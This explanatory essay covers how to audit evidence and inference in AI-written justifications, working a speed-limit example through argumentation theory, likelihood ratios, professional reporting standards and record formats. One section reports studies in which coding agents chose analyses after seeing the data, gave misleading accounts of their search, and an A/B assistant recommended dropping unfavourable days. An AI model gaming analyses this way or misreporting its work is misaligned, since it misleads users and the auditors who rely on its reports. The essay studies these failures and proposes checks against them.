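Now suppose the council lowered the limit because of an unusually bad year. The road had averaged 29 injury crashes a year over the previous five years, then had 40. A count near 29 was likely the following year even under the old limit, so the council would have seen about 28 crashes anyway. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean.) The bad year weakens the inference that the new limit caused the fall, but it is no reason to think the limit failed. The limit may have prevented several crashes, but we can't tell from these two counts.

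Toulmin's "rebuttal" covers more than Pollock's rebutting defeaters, so the terms are easy to confuse. All three exceptions in the table of Toulmin's parts are undercutting defeaters in Pollock's sense. A bypass, breath tests or a bad year would each give another explanation for the fall without showing that the limit had no effect.

The difference affects what the council should do next. If speeds did not change, the council has reason to think the limit isn't working and might look at enforcement. If the year before was unusually bad, it needs a better comparison, such as similar roads that kept the old limit. An auditor who reports the bad year as proof that the limit failed could lead the council to scrap a limit that works.

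### Walton's schemes and their critical questions

An auditor also has to think of the defeaters. Douglas Walton, a Canadian argumentation theorist, collected common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes, and attached a list of critical questions to each. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) describes these questions as a way to find an argument's blind spots. The answers may provide rebutting or undercutting defeaters.

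One scheme covers arguments from expert opinion. In the version that Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008, the premises are that a source is an expert in the subject a statement belongs to and that the source asserts the statement. The conclusion is that the statement is true. An AI system makes this kind of argument when it tells the councillor that lower limits prevent crashes because a road-safety institute's report says so. The scheme has six critical questions.

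| Critical question | Applied to the institute's report |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Has the institute done sound work before? |
| Field: is the source an expert in the field that the statement is in? | Does the institute study crashes, or mainly road surfaces? |
| Opinion: what did the source assert that implies the statement? | Does the report credit the lower limits, or say only that crashes fell? |
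| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Does a company that sells speed cameras pay for the institute's research? |
| Consistency: does the statement agree with what other experts assert? | What have other road-safety researchers concluded? |
| Backup evidence: does the source base its assertion on evidence? | Which crash counts and comparison roads did the institute use? |

If other researchers have concluded that lower limits make no difference, their view is a rebutting defeater. Funding from a camera company would be an undercutting defeater, because the institute could have an interest in the result and still be right. When asking about backup evidence, the auditor may find the institute's own data. If the data are good enough, the justification can start from them instead of relying on the institute's reputation.

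Only the answer to a question can defeat an argument. Finding out that a camera company pays the institute would weaken the argument, but asking whether it does would not. If merely asking were enough, an auditor could hold up any claim indefinitely by asking one more question, as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise does.

Arguments from cause to effect have their own critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri give the example of a speaker in a US political debate who argued that Americans would lose their jobs because people were pouring into the country. The critical questions concern how strong the generalisation linking migration to job losses is, and whether other factors might interfere in this case. A council that expects a lower speed limit to prevent crashes could face the same two questions. Lower limits may generally work, but a road with no police patrols could be an exception.

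The schemes do not cover every argument. Habernal and Gurevych report that when Walton applied fourteen of them to a collection of political arguments, 37.1% fitted none, though some of these might have fitted other schemes in the much longer full catalogue. Even when a scheme fits, its list of questions can be incomplete. Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared Walton's questions with those that two language models generated for the same debates. Walton's were mostly about how the premises relate to one another, while the models' were more often about evidence and the meaning of terms. Many of the models' questions were irrelevant or not critical, though newer models may do better. An auditor could start from Walton's list and use a model to suggest additions.

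### Dung's attack graphs

Defeaters can themselves be defeated, so an auditor may have to work through a chain of objections. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is one argument's attack on another. The graph leaves out the arguments' content, and an arrow may represent either a rebutting or an undercutting defeater.

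Dung defined several ways to decide which arguments to accept. The most cautious one produces the "grounded outcome". It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Any arguments left over are undecided.

Take three arguments about the council's road:

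1. The lower limit prevented crashes, because they fell from 40 to 28.
2. The counts don't show this, because the council acted after an unusually bad year and a fall was likely anyway.
3. The year was not unusual, because the road had between 38 and 42 crashes in each of the previous five years.

Argument 2 attacks argument 1, and argument 3 attacks argument 2. Nothing attacks argument 3, so we accept it and reject argument 2. Argument 1's only attacker has now been rejected, so the grounded outcome is to accept argument 1 as well as argument 3.

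The same procedure has a compact mathematical form. For any set of arguments S, let F(S) be the set of all arguments whose every attacker is attacked by some member of S. Start from the empty set ∅ and apply F repeatedly:

- F(∅) = {3}, because only argument 3 has no attackers.
- F({3}) = {1, 3}, because argument 3 attacks the only attacker of argument 1.
- F({1, 3}) = {1, 3}, so the procedure stops.

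The accepted arguments in the grounded outcome are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Argument 1 has been reinstated, meaning it is acceptable again because something defeated its attacker. In Pollock's swan example, Simon's remark likewise defeats the argument from Herbert's statement, which reinstates the conclusion that all swans are white.

Now suppose someone discovers that the counts for the previous five years cover a longer stretch of road. This is argument 4, and it attacks argument 3. Nothing attacks argument 4, so we accept it and reject argument 3. We therefore accept argument 2 and reject argument 1. This reverses the conclusion about whether the limit worked, although nobody has said anything new about the limit itself.

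The procedure cannot start when every argument has an attacker. In another of Pollock's examples, you are in a room without windows when Jones comes in and says that it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, then comes in and says that it isn't. The argument for rain and the argument against it attack each other, so F(∅) is empty and both remain undecided. Pollock calls this collective defeat and classes both arguments as defeated. On either account, you should not form a belief about whether it is raining until you learn more.

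Software can compute the grounded outcome of much larger graphs, but the result depends on the arguments and arrows that people or programs have entered. In this basic form all attacks count equally, so an objection based on a rumour can defeat an argument based on certified police records. Objections that nobody raises have no effect, so if a bypass opened that spring and no one mentions it, argument 1 may be accepted in error. The record should also keep defeated arguments. If the auditor had deleted argument 2 after argument 3 defeated it, the discovery about the longer stretch of road would have removed argument 3 and left argument 1 unopposed.

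## How science and the professions weigh evidence and mark off judgement

In Dung's basic scheme every objection counts equally, so an auditor can use it to find which arguments survive but not how strongly the evidence supports them. A fall from 40 crashes to 28 gives some support to the claim that the lower limit prevented crashes. To measure how much, statisticians calculate how probable a count of 28 would be under each of two rival hypotheses.

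### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence E if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The evidence favours H₁ if the ratio is above 1, H₂ if it is below 1, and neither if it is exactly 1.

Crash counts are usually modelled first with the Poisson distribution. If a road's expected count is μ crashes a year and crashes happen independently, the probability of exactly k crashes in a year is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the road's expected count fell by 30%, from 40 to 28, and H₂ the hypothesis that it stayed at 40. The probability of exactly 28 crashes is then about 7.5% under H₁ and 1.0% under H₂. Both are small because any exact count is improbable, but only their ratio matters. The k! cancels in the ratio, leaving (28/40)²⁸ × e¹², so a count of 28 favours a 30% cut over no change by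 about 7.5 to 1.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 7.5 therefore makes the odds of a 30% cut 7.5 to 1 only if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand. A councillor who thought they were should now put the chance of a cut at 88%, but one who began at 10 to 1 against should put it at only 43%. The press office's announcement in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (90% against 60%).

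The calculation also treats the expected rate of 40 as known, but it is one year's count and so is subject to chance. An analyst can allow for this by looking only at how the 68 crashes divided between the two years. The ratio then drops from 7.5 to about 2.9, although the police counts have not changed.

### The requirement of total evidence

Now suppose that crashes on similar roads, which kept their old limits, fell from 400 to 290 over the same two years, perhaps because the winter was mild. The same proportional fall would have brought the council's road from 40 crashes to 29 without the lower limit. If the limit cut crashes by a further 30%, the expected count would be 20.3. The probability of exactly 28 crashes is about 7.4% if the limit had no effect and 2.0% if it made the further cut, so the count now favours no effect by about 3.6 to 1.

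The first calculation was correct. It compared a lower crash rate with an unchanged one, and the road's crash rate probably did fall. But a councillor who reads "7.5 to 1" in a reply about the speed limit will take it as support for the limit, and the data from the comparison roads reverse that conclusion.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap explained how both figures can be correct. He wrote c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, which he described in *On Inductive Logic* as a logical relation between two sentences. New evidence gives us a different e, so it never makes an old value of c(h, e) wrong. Carnap's rule for choosing which e to use when forming beliefs, the "requirement of total evidence", is to use all the relevant evidence available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed this requirement in the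 methodology of induction, the advice on how to apply inductive logic.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, stressed that only non-deductive arguments need such a rule, because two such arguments can have true premises and still support opposite conclusions.

An auditor can therefore check every item in a justification, find them all accurate, and still be misled. The police counts are real and the system quoted them correctly, but it left out the other roads, and nobody will discover this by following the references. A system cannot list everything it knows, but it can state what kinds of evidence it looked for, what it found on each side, and what it did not look for. If the system reports that it examined no comparison roads, the auditor knows to start there.

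### Reporting only the analysis that fits

A system can also select among its own analyses, and the main accounts of evidence differ on what goes wrong when it does. Suppose, leaving aside the mild winter, that the council lowered the speed limit on 20 roads, each of which would average 40 crashes a year if the change had no effect. The system analyses all 20 roads and reports only the one that had 28 crashes.

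On the likelihood account, the evidence that data provide about a hypothesis depends only on how probable each rival hypothesis makes those data. The count on the reported road favours a 30% cut there by 7.5 to 1, however many other roads the system analysed.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo considers the procedure that produced a result. In her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. If the limit does nothing, a road named in advance has about a 3% chance of 28 crashes or fewer. (This is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme.) With 20 roads to choose from, the chance that at least one has 28 or fewer is about 45%. The claim has not passed a severe test, because the system would have had something to report nearly half the time even if every limit were useless.

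Bayesians often reach the same practical conclusion by different reasoning. If the claim is that lower limits prevent crashes in general, the other 19 counts are relevant and must be included under the requirement of total evidence. If those roads had averaged 40 crashes each, the 20 counts together would overwhelmingly favour no effect over a 30% cut everywhere. A Bayesian who receives only the report must also consider how likely the system was to send one, which is again about 45% if no limit works.

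The dispute remains when all 20 counts are disclosed and the claim concerns only the one road. Mayo thinks it matters greatly whether the system chose that road before or after seeing the counts. A likelihoodist thinks it doesn't matter, and a Bayesian will agree with the likelihoodist unless the choice reveals something about the road itself.

Likelihoodists and Mayo each have an awkward case to explain. Suppose you shuffle a pack, turn over one card and get the ace of diamonds. That card favours the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis of an ordinary pack by 52 to 1. Likelihoodists accept this but say that the trick pack was too improbable beforehand for the ratio to make it believable. Mayo can say that the test was worthless because someone could have invented a trick pack to match whichever card turned up. Her critics reply that, on her view, two researchers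 with identical data may have to report different evidence because one of them had planned to run more tests.

| Account | What determines the strength of the evidence | What a justification must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the data are under each hypothesis | The relevant data, the two hypotheses, and the model that gives the probabilities |
| Bayesian | The same probabilities, which then combine with the odds beforehand | All of the above and the prior odds, plus the rule for choosing what to report if any results stay hidden |
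| Severe testing | How probably the procedure would have exposed the claim if it were false | The data and the model, plus every analysis the system ran, which ones it had planned, and why it stopped |

A system's designers should disclose everything in the last column. Software can easily log its analyses, and a reader who thinks the number of analyses is irrelevant can ignore it.

### What coding agents do when asked for a finding

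Many researchers now use coding agents, language models that can write and run their own programs, to analyse data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how these agents select results. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and many outcomes, from earnings to psychological distress, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so an analysis fixed in advance would produce a false finding in about 5% of datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

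The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data. The analyses themselves were sound. When the researchers ran Luna's programs on fresh data that again contained no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. An auditor who checked the code would have found nothing wrong with it.

The agents' own accounts of their searches were unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna tried six outcomes, called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", and chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. Some agents tried to correct for having run several tests, but such a correction leaves out the tests an agent would have run if the data had looked different. A log omits these too, because it contains only the analyses the agent ran, so it falls short of the disclosure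 that severe testing requires.

Gunsilius and colleagues fill the gap by running the agent again, which nobody can do with a human researcher's unrecorded choices. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and settles on one analysis, with a p-value u and the code to reproduce it.
2. Software draws many small random samples from the data and runs that code on each. It sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is u or less, and the rest.
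3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse samples from both groups without knowing about the first run. The software records how often they choose the original analysis: a₁ is the share in the favourable group and a₀ the share in the rest.
4. The corrected p-value is u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. The more its choice depends on favourable results, the larger the corrected p-value. In one application, the researchers gave Luna survey data on fast-food restaurants from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Luna reported that the higher wage had increased employment, with p = 0.0252. Its copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.0433. After allowing for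 the limited number of reruns, the researchers could no longer call the result significant.

In the simulated trials with no real effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But it also misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When there was a modest effect on employment, the fixed test detected it in 78.8% of datasets and the corrected test in 49.5%. The correction also needs hundreds or thousands of reruns, and for 19 of the 99 simulated datasets no copy chose the original analysis. Fixing the analysis in advance takes less computation, but requires knowing the question beforehand.

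The correction also assumes that the user's request stays fixed, which is not always the case. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI assistant for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users. Experimenters wanted positive results, and some asked whether any seven-day period was significant or whether there was a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. The assistant sometimes recommended removing data from unfavourable days. The platform's staff now audit completed sessions for such searches for favourable results, which rerunning the assistant with the user's last request would not have revealed.

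Reading the final report does not reveal them either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions from the same data, yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Human experts judged a sample of 40 reports, of which 31 received a pass from a majority of the experts.

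When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, they found the same effect of assigned beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model from the original study, but no effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. This may therefore have been a weakness of older models. Reviewers would still face the same difficulty, because an analysis can be free of errors whatever led the agent to choose it.

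Miao and colleagues propose a different check, the m-value, which compares a reported result with the analyses logged from many agents. It is twice the share of acceptable analyses with results at least as extreme in the same direction, so a small m-value marks a claim that few other reasonable analyses would support. For Luna's immigration finding, about 12% of the logged analyses gave a result at least as negative, and the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23. In the reruns, however, Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable. An auditor could use both checks, because an agent can select a result for its significance even when many other analyses would agree with it.

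Bias can also enter after the analysis is finished. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two agents with prompts that included a belief about the answer. The belief had little effect on the estimates from either agent's regressions. For one agent, it mainly changed what the agent concluded from those estimates. In one run, the test required by the agent's own plan was not significant. The agent conceded that its conclusion was "sensitive to the choice of summary statistic", then relied on a looser test instead. If a report separates its estimates from its verdict, a reader can at least see where the bias entered.

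### Separate columns in medical guidelines

Several professions already require people to state evidence and inference separately. Panels that write medical guidelines often use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and moving from it to recommendations. They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. GRADE's glossary, *Evidence to decision frameworks*, defines certainty in a systematic review as "the extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct". Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts as low. The panel then lowers the rating for faults such as a risk of bias or inconsistent results.

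The rating is not itself a recommendation. A panel may be certain that a drug works and still advise against it because it costs too much or because patients dislike its side effects. Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*, introduced tables for this further step. DECIDE's *Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework*, a guide to the tables, lists their parts. Beside each criterion stand the "judgements that the panel members must make", the "research evidence to inform each of those judgements", and any additional considerations. The panel's conclusions come after the criteria. A council could fill in such a table for its speed limit (the cost and the survey are invented):

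| Criterion | Judgement | Research evidence | Additional considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the benefit? | Small or none | Crashes fell from 40 to 28 here, and from 400 to 290 on similar roads | The year before may have been unusually bad |
| How large are the costs? | Small | New signs cost £6,000 | Enforcement would take police time |
| Will residents accept it? | Probably | 61% of those surveyed approved | The bus company objects |

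A councillor who thinks £6,000 is a lot of money can change "small" to "moderate" and leave the evidence column as it is. An auditor can also see if a judgement has no evidence beside it. The division isn't perfect, since somebody has to choose which studies go in the evidence column and judge how certain the evidence is. The guide also allows the people who prepare the table to suggest draft judgements. If an AI system does this, the panel may simply accept its suggestions, and the table would then make the result look more considered than it was. To find out whether the tables improve decisions, researchers would have to compare panels that use them with panels that don't.

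### Information, assumptions and judgements in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies adopted a similar rule after their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes turned out to be badly flawed. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress passed a law in 2004 that made the agencies evaluate the quality of their analysis, and the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the law into practice in 2007.

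The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. It requires reports to "clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information" from those "that convey assumptions or judgments". It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgements as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions".

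The three categories are more useful to an auditor than GRADE's two columns because they separate out the assumptions, which often contain the weak point. Analysts must state an assumption when an argument would fail without it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how their judgement would be affected if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgement. In the terms of argumentation theory, analysts should supply some of the defeaters in advance.

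A report on the speed limit in this style might read:

- **Information:** Injury crashes fell from 40 to 28 on this road and from 400 to 290 on similar roads that kept the old limit.
- **Assumption:** Weather and traffic changed in the same way on all these roads. If a bypass relieved only this one, the limit may have done even less than the counts suggest.
- **Judgement:** It is unlikely that the limit cut crashes by a further 30%.

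The directive defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20 to 45% and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%. If the only possibilities are no extra effect and a further 30% cut, and the council thought them equally probable beforehand, a ratio of 3.6 to 1 against the cut gives the cut a probability of about 22%.

Analysts must also distinguish the probability of an event from their confidence in the basis for that probability, and may not put both in one sentence. A council might give a 22% chance based on two counts, or give the same 22% after ten years of careful comparison. It would take much less new evidence to change the first estimate.

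Other standards in the directive cover the selection of evidence. Analysts should draw on all the relevant information available and acknowledge significant information both for and against their judgements. This is a practical version of the requirement of total evidence, though analysts have considerable discretion over what counts as "significant".

The directive requires every agency to review its reports against the standards, but it contains no evidence that the standards make judgements more accurate. The reviews depend on how well reviewers can score a report, and van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, argued that the scale they use has many problems. A report's judgement can also be wrong even when the report carefully separates it from the information.

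### Forensic reports without a verdict

Forensic scientists go further and leave the final judgement to someone else. In the UK, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* requires an expert to evaluate findings "in the light of at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions". The expert typically reports a likelihood ratio, as a number or in words. The document adds that "it is the propositions that are the given". For a shoe print, for example, the expert says how probable the findings are if the suspect's shoe made the print and how probable they are if another shoe did, but not how probable it is that the suspect's shoe made it.

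Suppose a print at a burglary matches the suspect's shoe, and one shoe in 1,000 would match it equally well. If the suspect's shoe made the print, a match is practically certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If 10,000 other people in the town were each as likely as the suspect to be the burglar, about ten of them would also have matching shoes, so the chance that the suspect left the print is about 1 in 11, or 9%. If instead a camera shows that only the suspect and one other person entered the building, the same match raises the chance to 99.9%.

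The shoe expert can't know which situation applies, because the camera footage is for the court to consider. In van Egmond's *Interview with Didier Meuwly*, Charles Berger of the Netherlands Forensic Institute recalls often disappointing lawyers who wanted the probability that the suspect did it. He explains that logic limits what he can conclude from his observations. Even certainty about the shoe would not prove guilt, since the suspect may have had an innocent reason to be there.

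The Netherlands Forensic Institute has used this approach throughout its work since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), and the European network of forensic laboratories recommends it. But a likelihood ratio still involves judgement. Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method* reports an objection from researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that experts using different statistical techniques can compute quite different ratios from the same evidence, and that jurors cannot tell which one to adopt. The police counts had the same problem, since the ratio was 7.5 if the earlier rate counts as known and 2.9 if it doesn't. A justification that gives a likelihood ratio should therefore state the model and assumptions behind it.

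It's also unclear how well people understand these ratios. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) reviews research on whether numbers or words work better and concludes that existing studies do not answer the question. A juror who hears that a match is "1,000 times more probable" if the suspect left the print may well misremember this as meaning that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to have done it.

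Researchers have a better way to check software that computes likelihood ratios. They run it on pairs of samples whose true origin they know and calculate the "log-likelihood ratio cost", a penalty that grows when the software strongly supports the wrong hypothesis. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues review its use in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*. A perfect system would score 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis, scores 1. The test needs many cases with known answers. These are easy to make with shoes and fingerprints, but nobody has a collection of roads for which they know how many crashes the lower speed limit prevented.

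## Record formats that keep evidence and inference apart

Medical panels, intelligence analysts and forensic experts keep evidence and judgement apart in documents written by and for people. A program can check such a document, or update it when a fact changes, only if it has a fixed format. The format needs to hold statements labelled by type, the links between them, the exact place each piece of evidence appears in its source, the author of each item, and a history of changes.

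The speed-limit justification might look like this as a record (the page numbers and dates are fictional):

| Item | Type | Statement | Rests on | Entered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence | 40 injury crashes in the year before the change | Police file, page 3, row 12 | Database query, 4 May |
| 2 | Evidence | 28 injury crashes in the year after | Police file, page 4, row 12 | Database query, 4 May |
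| 3 | Conclusion | Injury crashes fell by 30% | Items 1 and 2 | Calculator, 4 May |
| 4 | Warrant | If crashes on a road fall after its limit comes down, and traffic has not changed, the lower limit prevented crashes | Studies of other roads | Language model, 4 May |
| 5 | Assumption | Traffic on this road did not change | Nothing yet | Language model, 4 May |
| 6 | Conclusion | The lower limit prevented crashes | Items 3, 4 and 5 | Language model, 4 May |

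An auditor can check item 2 against one row on one page. The last column shows that a language model drew the causal conclusion, which the phrase "police data show" concealed. Item 5 has no supporting evidence, so the auditor knows to check it first.

Suppose that on 20 May the police announce that the count of 28 covered only ten months. The history should keep the original item 2 and add a dated note that it was withdrawn. Anyone who used the record before 20 May can then see what they relied on.

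### Nanopublications and micropublications

Scientists had formats for recording claims separately from their evidence before language models could write justifications. Around 2010, life science researchers proposed the nanopublication, a very small machine-readable publication that contains a single assertion, such as a link between a gene and a disease. It also contains the assertion's provenance, such as the study behind it, and records who created the nanopublication and when.

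Item 6 would fit less well. Someone could publish "the lower limit prevented crashes" with the police file as its provenance, and the format would not require them to state the warrant or the assumption about traffic. Micropublications, which Clark, Ciccarese and Goble introduced in 2014, can record more of the argument. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes them as representing claims, evidence and support relations in biomedical communication. A micropublication can be just one statement with its author, or it can link a claim to the data, methods and other statements that support or challenge it. All six items could form a single micropublication, but readers or other software would still have to determine whether the claim survives a challenge.

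### Two graphs and a person's consent

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for analysing document collections with a language model's help. It stores arguments as graphs, with Toulmin's parts as the node types. A language model first reads the documents and produces the corpus graph, in which the extracted items link back to their source passages. Nobody can change this graph during the analysis. The analyst works in a separate inquiry graph, which can refer to extracted items and also holds the analyst's own additions. Two analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about the council's road from the same extracted counts, and an auditor could compare their work item by item.

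The analyst can add, link, relabel and delete items in the inquiry graph, and can mark them as confirmed, questioned or rejected. The model can only make proposals. If it proposes the warrant in item 4, that warrant stays out of the argument until the analyst accepts it with the PROMOTE command.

In one scenario by GroundWork's designers, Vink and colleagues, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer immunotherapy helps patients. The software finds sixteen items in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice, and the one clinical trial found no added benefit. The argument for the drug depends on the assumption that what works in mice will work in patients. No paper in the collection states that assumption, so the software marks it as inferred. The researcher then limits the claim to mice. The designers wrote this scenario themselves, so it doesn't test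 the software.

They also showed GroundWork to four professionals: a data analyst at a consultancy, a start-up executive, an attorney and an immunologist. Each had one session of about an hour, with an interview and a guided walkthrough. The experts recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, but they distinguished an item's role in an argument from its standing as evidence, which the graph did not. For the attorney, a supreme court ruling could outweigh any amount of material from lower courts. The immunologist did not treat papers as established evidence before peer review. The data analyst was wary of combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019.

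The speed-limit record has the same shortcoming. A police count and a resident's recollection could both appear as "evidence", with identical links. Vink and colleagues conclude that a record should store role, provenance and standing separately, and that experts should judge the standing. Their study had four participants, all from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how widely professionals share this view, though GRADE panels already rate the certainty of evidence separately.

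### No lasting change without a record

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format for agents that act on their conclusions. It also proposes a rule that an agent must write a record before making any lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan. Each record states the type of claim, the evidence, the warrants, the objections, any missing evidence and a verdict. Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft but makes it possible to investigate a crash.

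Their main worked example resembles the councillor's question. Someone argues that students who take music lessons score higher on maths tests, so schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores. The example divides this into three claims, each with its own verdict:

- Music students score higher. This is provisionally acceptable if the data support it.
- Music lessons raise scores. The verdict is "defer", because family income and parental involvement could explain both the lessons and the scores. The missing evidence is a study that assigns lessons at random, or something close to one.
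- Schools should fund music to raise scores. The verdict is "reject", because the recommendation depends on the unsettled causal claim.

A TRACE record for the council would label item 6 as a causal claim, list crash counts from similar roads as missing, and probably give the verdict "defer". The verdict covers only how well the evidence supports the claim. TRACE calls the software or person reading the record a consumer. Each consumer decides what to do under its own policy, so a cautious one may hold back even when the verdict is favourable.

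Chang and Chang report no performance results. They specify an experiment comparing two otherwise identical agents, one that stores memories only through TRACE and one that stores them freely, but leave running it to future work. They also concede that TRACE may often do no better than a simpler filter at deciding what to accept, and expect its advantage to be the reasons it preserves. It is still unclear whether those reasons lead to better decisions.

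### A checker that computes each claim's status

He and Liu give more of the assessment to a program. In their language, Lara, which they designed for AI research agents, an author pairs each claim's English sentence with a formal statement, then declares the evidence, the inference steps and the known objections. A small program, the checker, tests whether each step has the support that its rule requires. It then applies the cautious procedure for Dung's attack graphs and gives each claim one of four statuses:

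- **Justified:** at least one complete argument for the claim survives.
- **Defeated:** the claim has complete arguments, but objections have defeated them all.
- **Contested:** no argument for the claim is accepted, but at least one is undecided.
- **Gap:** the claim has no complete argument.

An author can fill a gap by supplying an argument, but must answer an objection to restore a defeated claim. He and Liu illustrate this with an imagined peer review, based on a real paper about shrinking neural networks. One claim starts as a gap because the paper reports a single run and no measure of variation. It becomes justified when the authors supply that measure and an argument that uses it. The reviewers' objections defeat a second claim until the authors answer them. A third claim stays defeated because the authors concede the point.

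The rules come from a policy that a record's author cannot alter. A policy can make some of an argument's critical questions compulsory, and the checker rejects any record that leaves one of these open. For example, a road-safety policy might make "Did traffic change?" a compulsory question for every before-and-after comparison.

The policy also controls which evidence the software admits. Each item has a provenance label and a kind, which is observed, attested, assumed or certified. In the speed-limit record, the two counts could be attested, because the police reported them, and item 5 is assumed. Before checking any argument, the software looks up each item's kind and provenance in a table. Depending on the entry, it admits the item, rejects the whole record, or quarantines the item. When it quarantines an item, it keeps a note for auditors but removes every argument that uses the item.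 It admits items with no entry, so an incomplete policy may admit more than intended.

To show the effect of withdrawing an assumption, He and Liu use a record that assumes Euclid's parallel postulate and contains a one-step deduction repeating the postulate as its conclusion. If the policy admits assumptions, the conclusion is justified. If it quarantines them, the conclusion becomes a gap, and if it rejects them, the checker stops without giving a status. The deduction is valid in all three cases. A policy that quarantined assumptions would similarly remove item 5 from the speed-limit record and make item 6 a gap. The 30% fall would still be justified because it depends only on the two counts.

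### What happens when the police withdraw the count

The designs differ most in how they handle a retraction. Suppose each holds the speed-limit record when the police withdraw the count of 28.

| Design | The withdrawn count | The causal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nanopublications | Stays in circulation, with a published retraction that points to it | Stays the same until someone follows the links |
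| GroundWork | Stays in the corpus graph, but the analyst can reject it or set it aside in the inquiry graph | Loses support, and the analyst decides whether to keep it |
| TRACE | Stays in the old version of the record | Needs a new verdict in a linked revision |
| Lara | Stays visible to auditors, under attack or in quarantine | Gets a new status from the checker |

GroundWork immediately updates its tally of support and marks any earlier model summary as out of date. In a legal scenario, a lawyer sets aside everything from an inspector general's report to see how much depends on it. Half the supporting evidence disappears, but other documents still support the claim. Vink and colleagues designed the system for a fixed collection of documents, so the council's analyst would have to enter a correction from a new document by hand. The system also has limited support for conditional claims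 such as item 6, which holds only if traffic did not change.

In TRACE, a consumer must never treat a record as accepted if its decisive evidence is unavailable. Chang and Chang point to truth-maintenance systems for how a record should change when a premise no longer holds. These programs, from the 1970s and 1980s, track which beliefs depend on which premises. Consumers must also write their decisions back into the record, so if the council's budget software had already spent money based on item 6, the council could find that decision and reconsider it. Neither GroundWork nor Lara has a comparable list of actions.

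Quarantining item 2 in Lara would also remove item 1, because quarantine works by kind and provenance, which are the same for both police counts. The author can instead declare an attack on item 2 alone, based on the statement that the count covers ten months, provided the policy treats that statement and item 2 as contrary. The attack reaches every argument that contains item 2, so it defeats both the 30% fall and the causal conclusion.

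That result is predictable, but it may be too harsh. Twenty-eight crashes in ten months is about 34 a year, so crashes probably still fell, by about 16%. An analyst would notice this, but it would not affect the result from Lara's checker until someone entered an argument based on the corrected figure.

Retracting evidence can also make a claim look stronger. Suppose an objection has defeated item 6 because traffic counters show that a bypass took a third of the cars off the road. If a policy quarantines the counter readings, the objection disappears, and a simple recalculation would make item 6 justified again. Lara therefore publishes "evidence-blocked" for claims whose status may depend on the removed evidence. He and Liu prove that any claim Lara publishes as justified after a quarantine would also be justified with the quarantined evidence restored.

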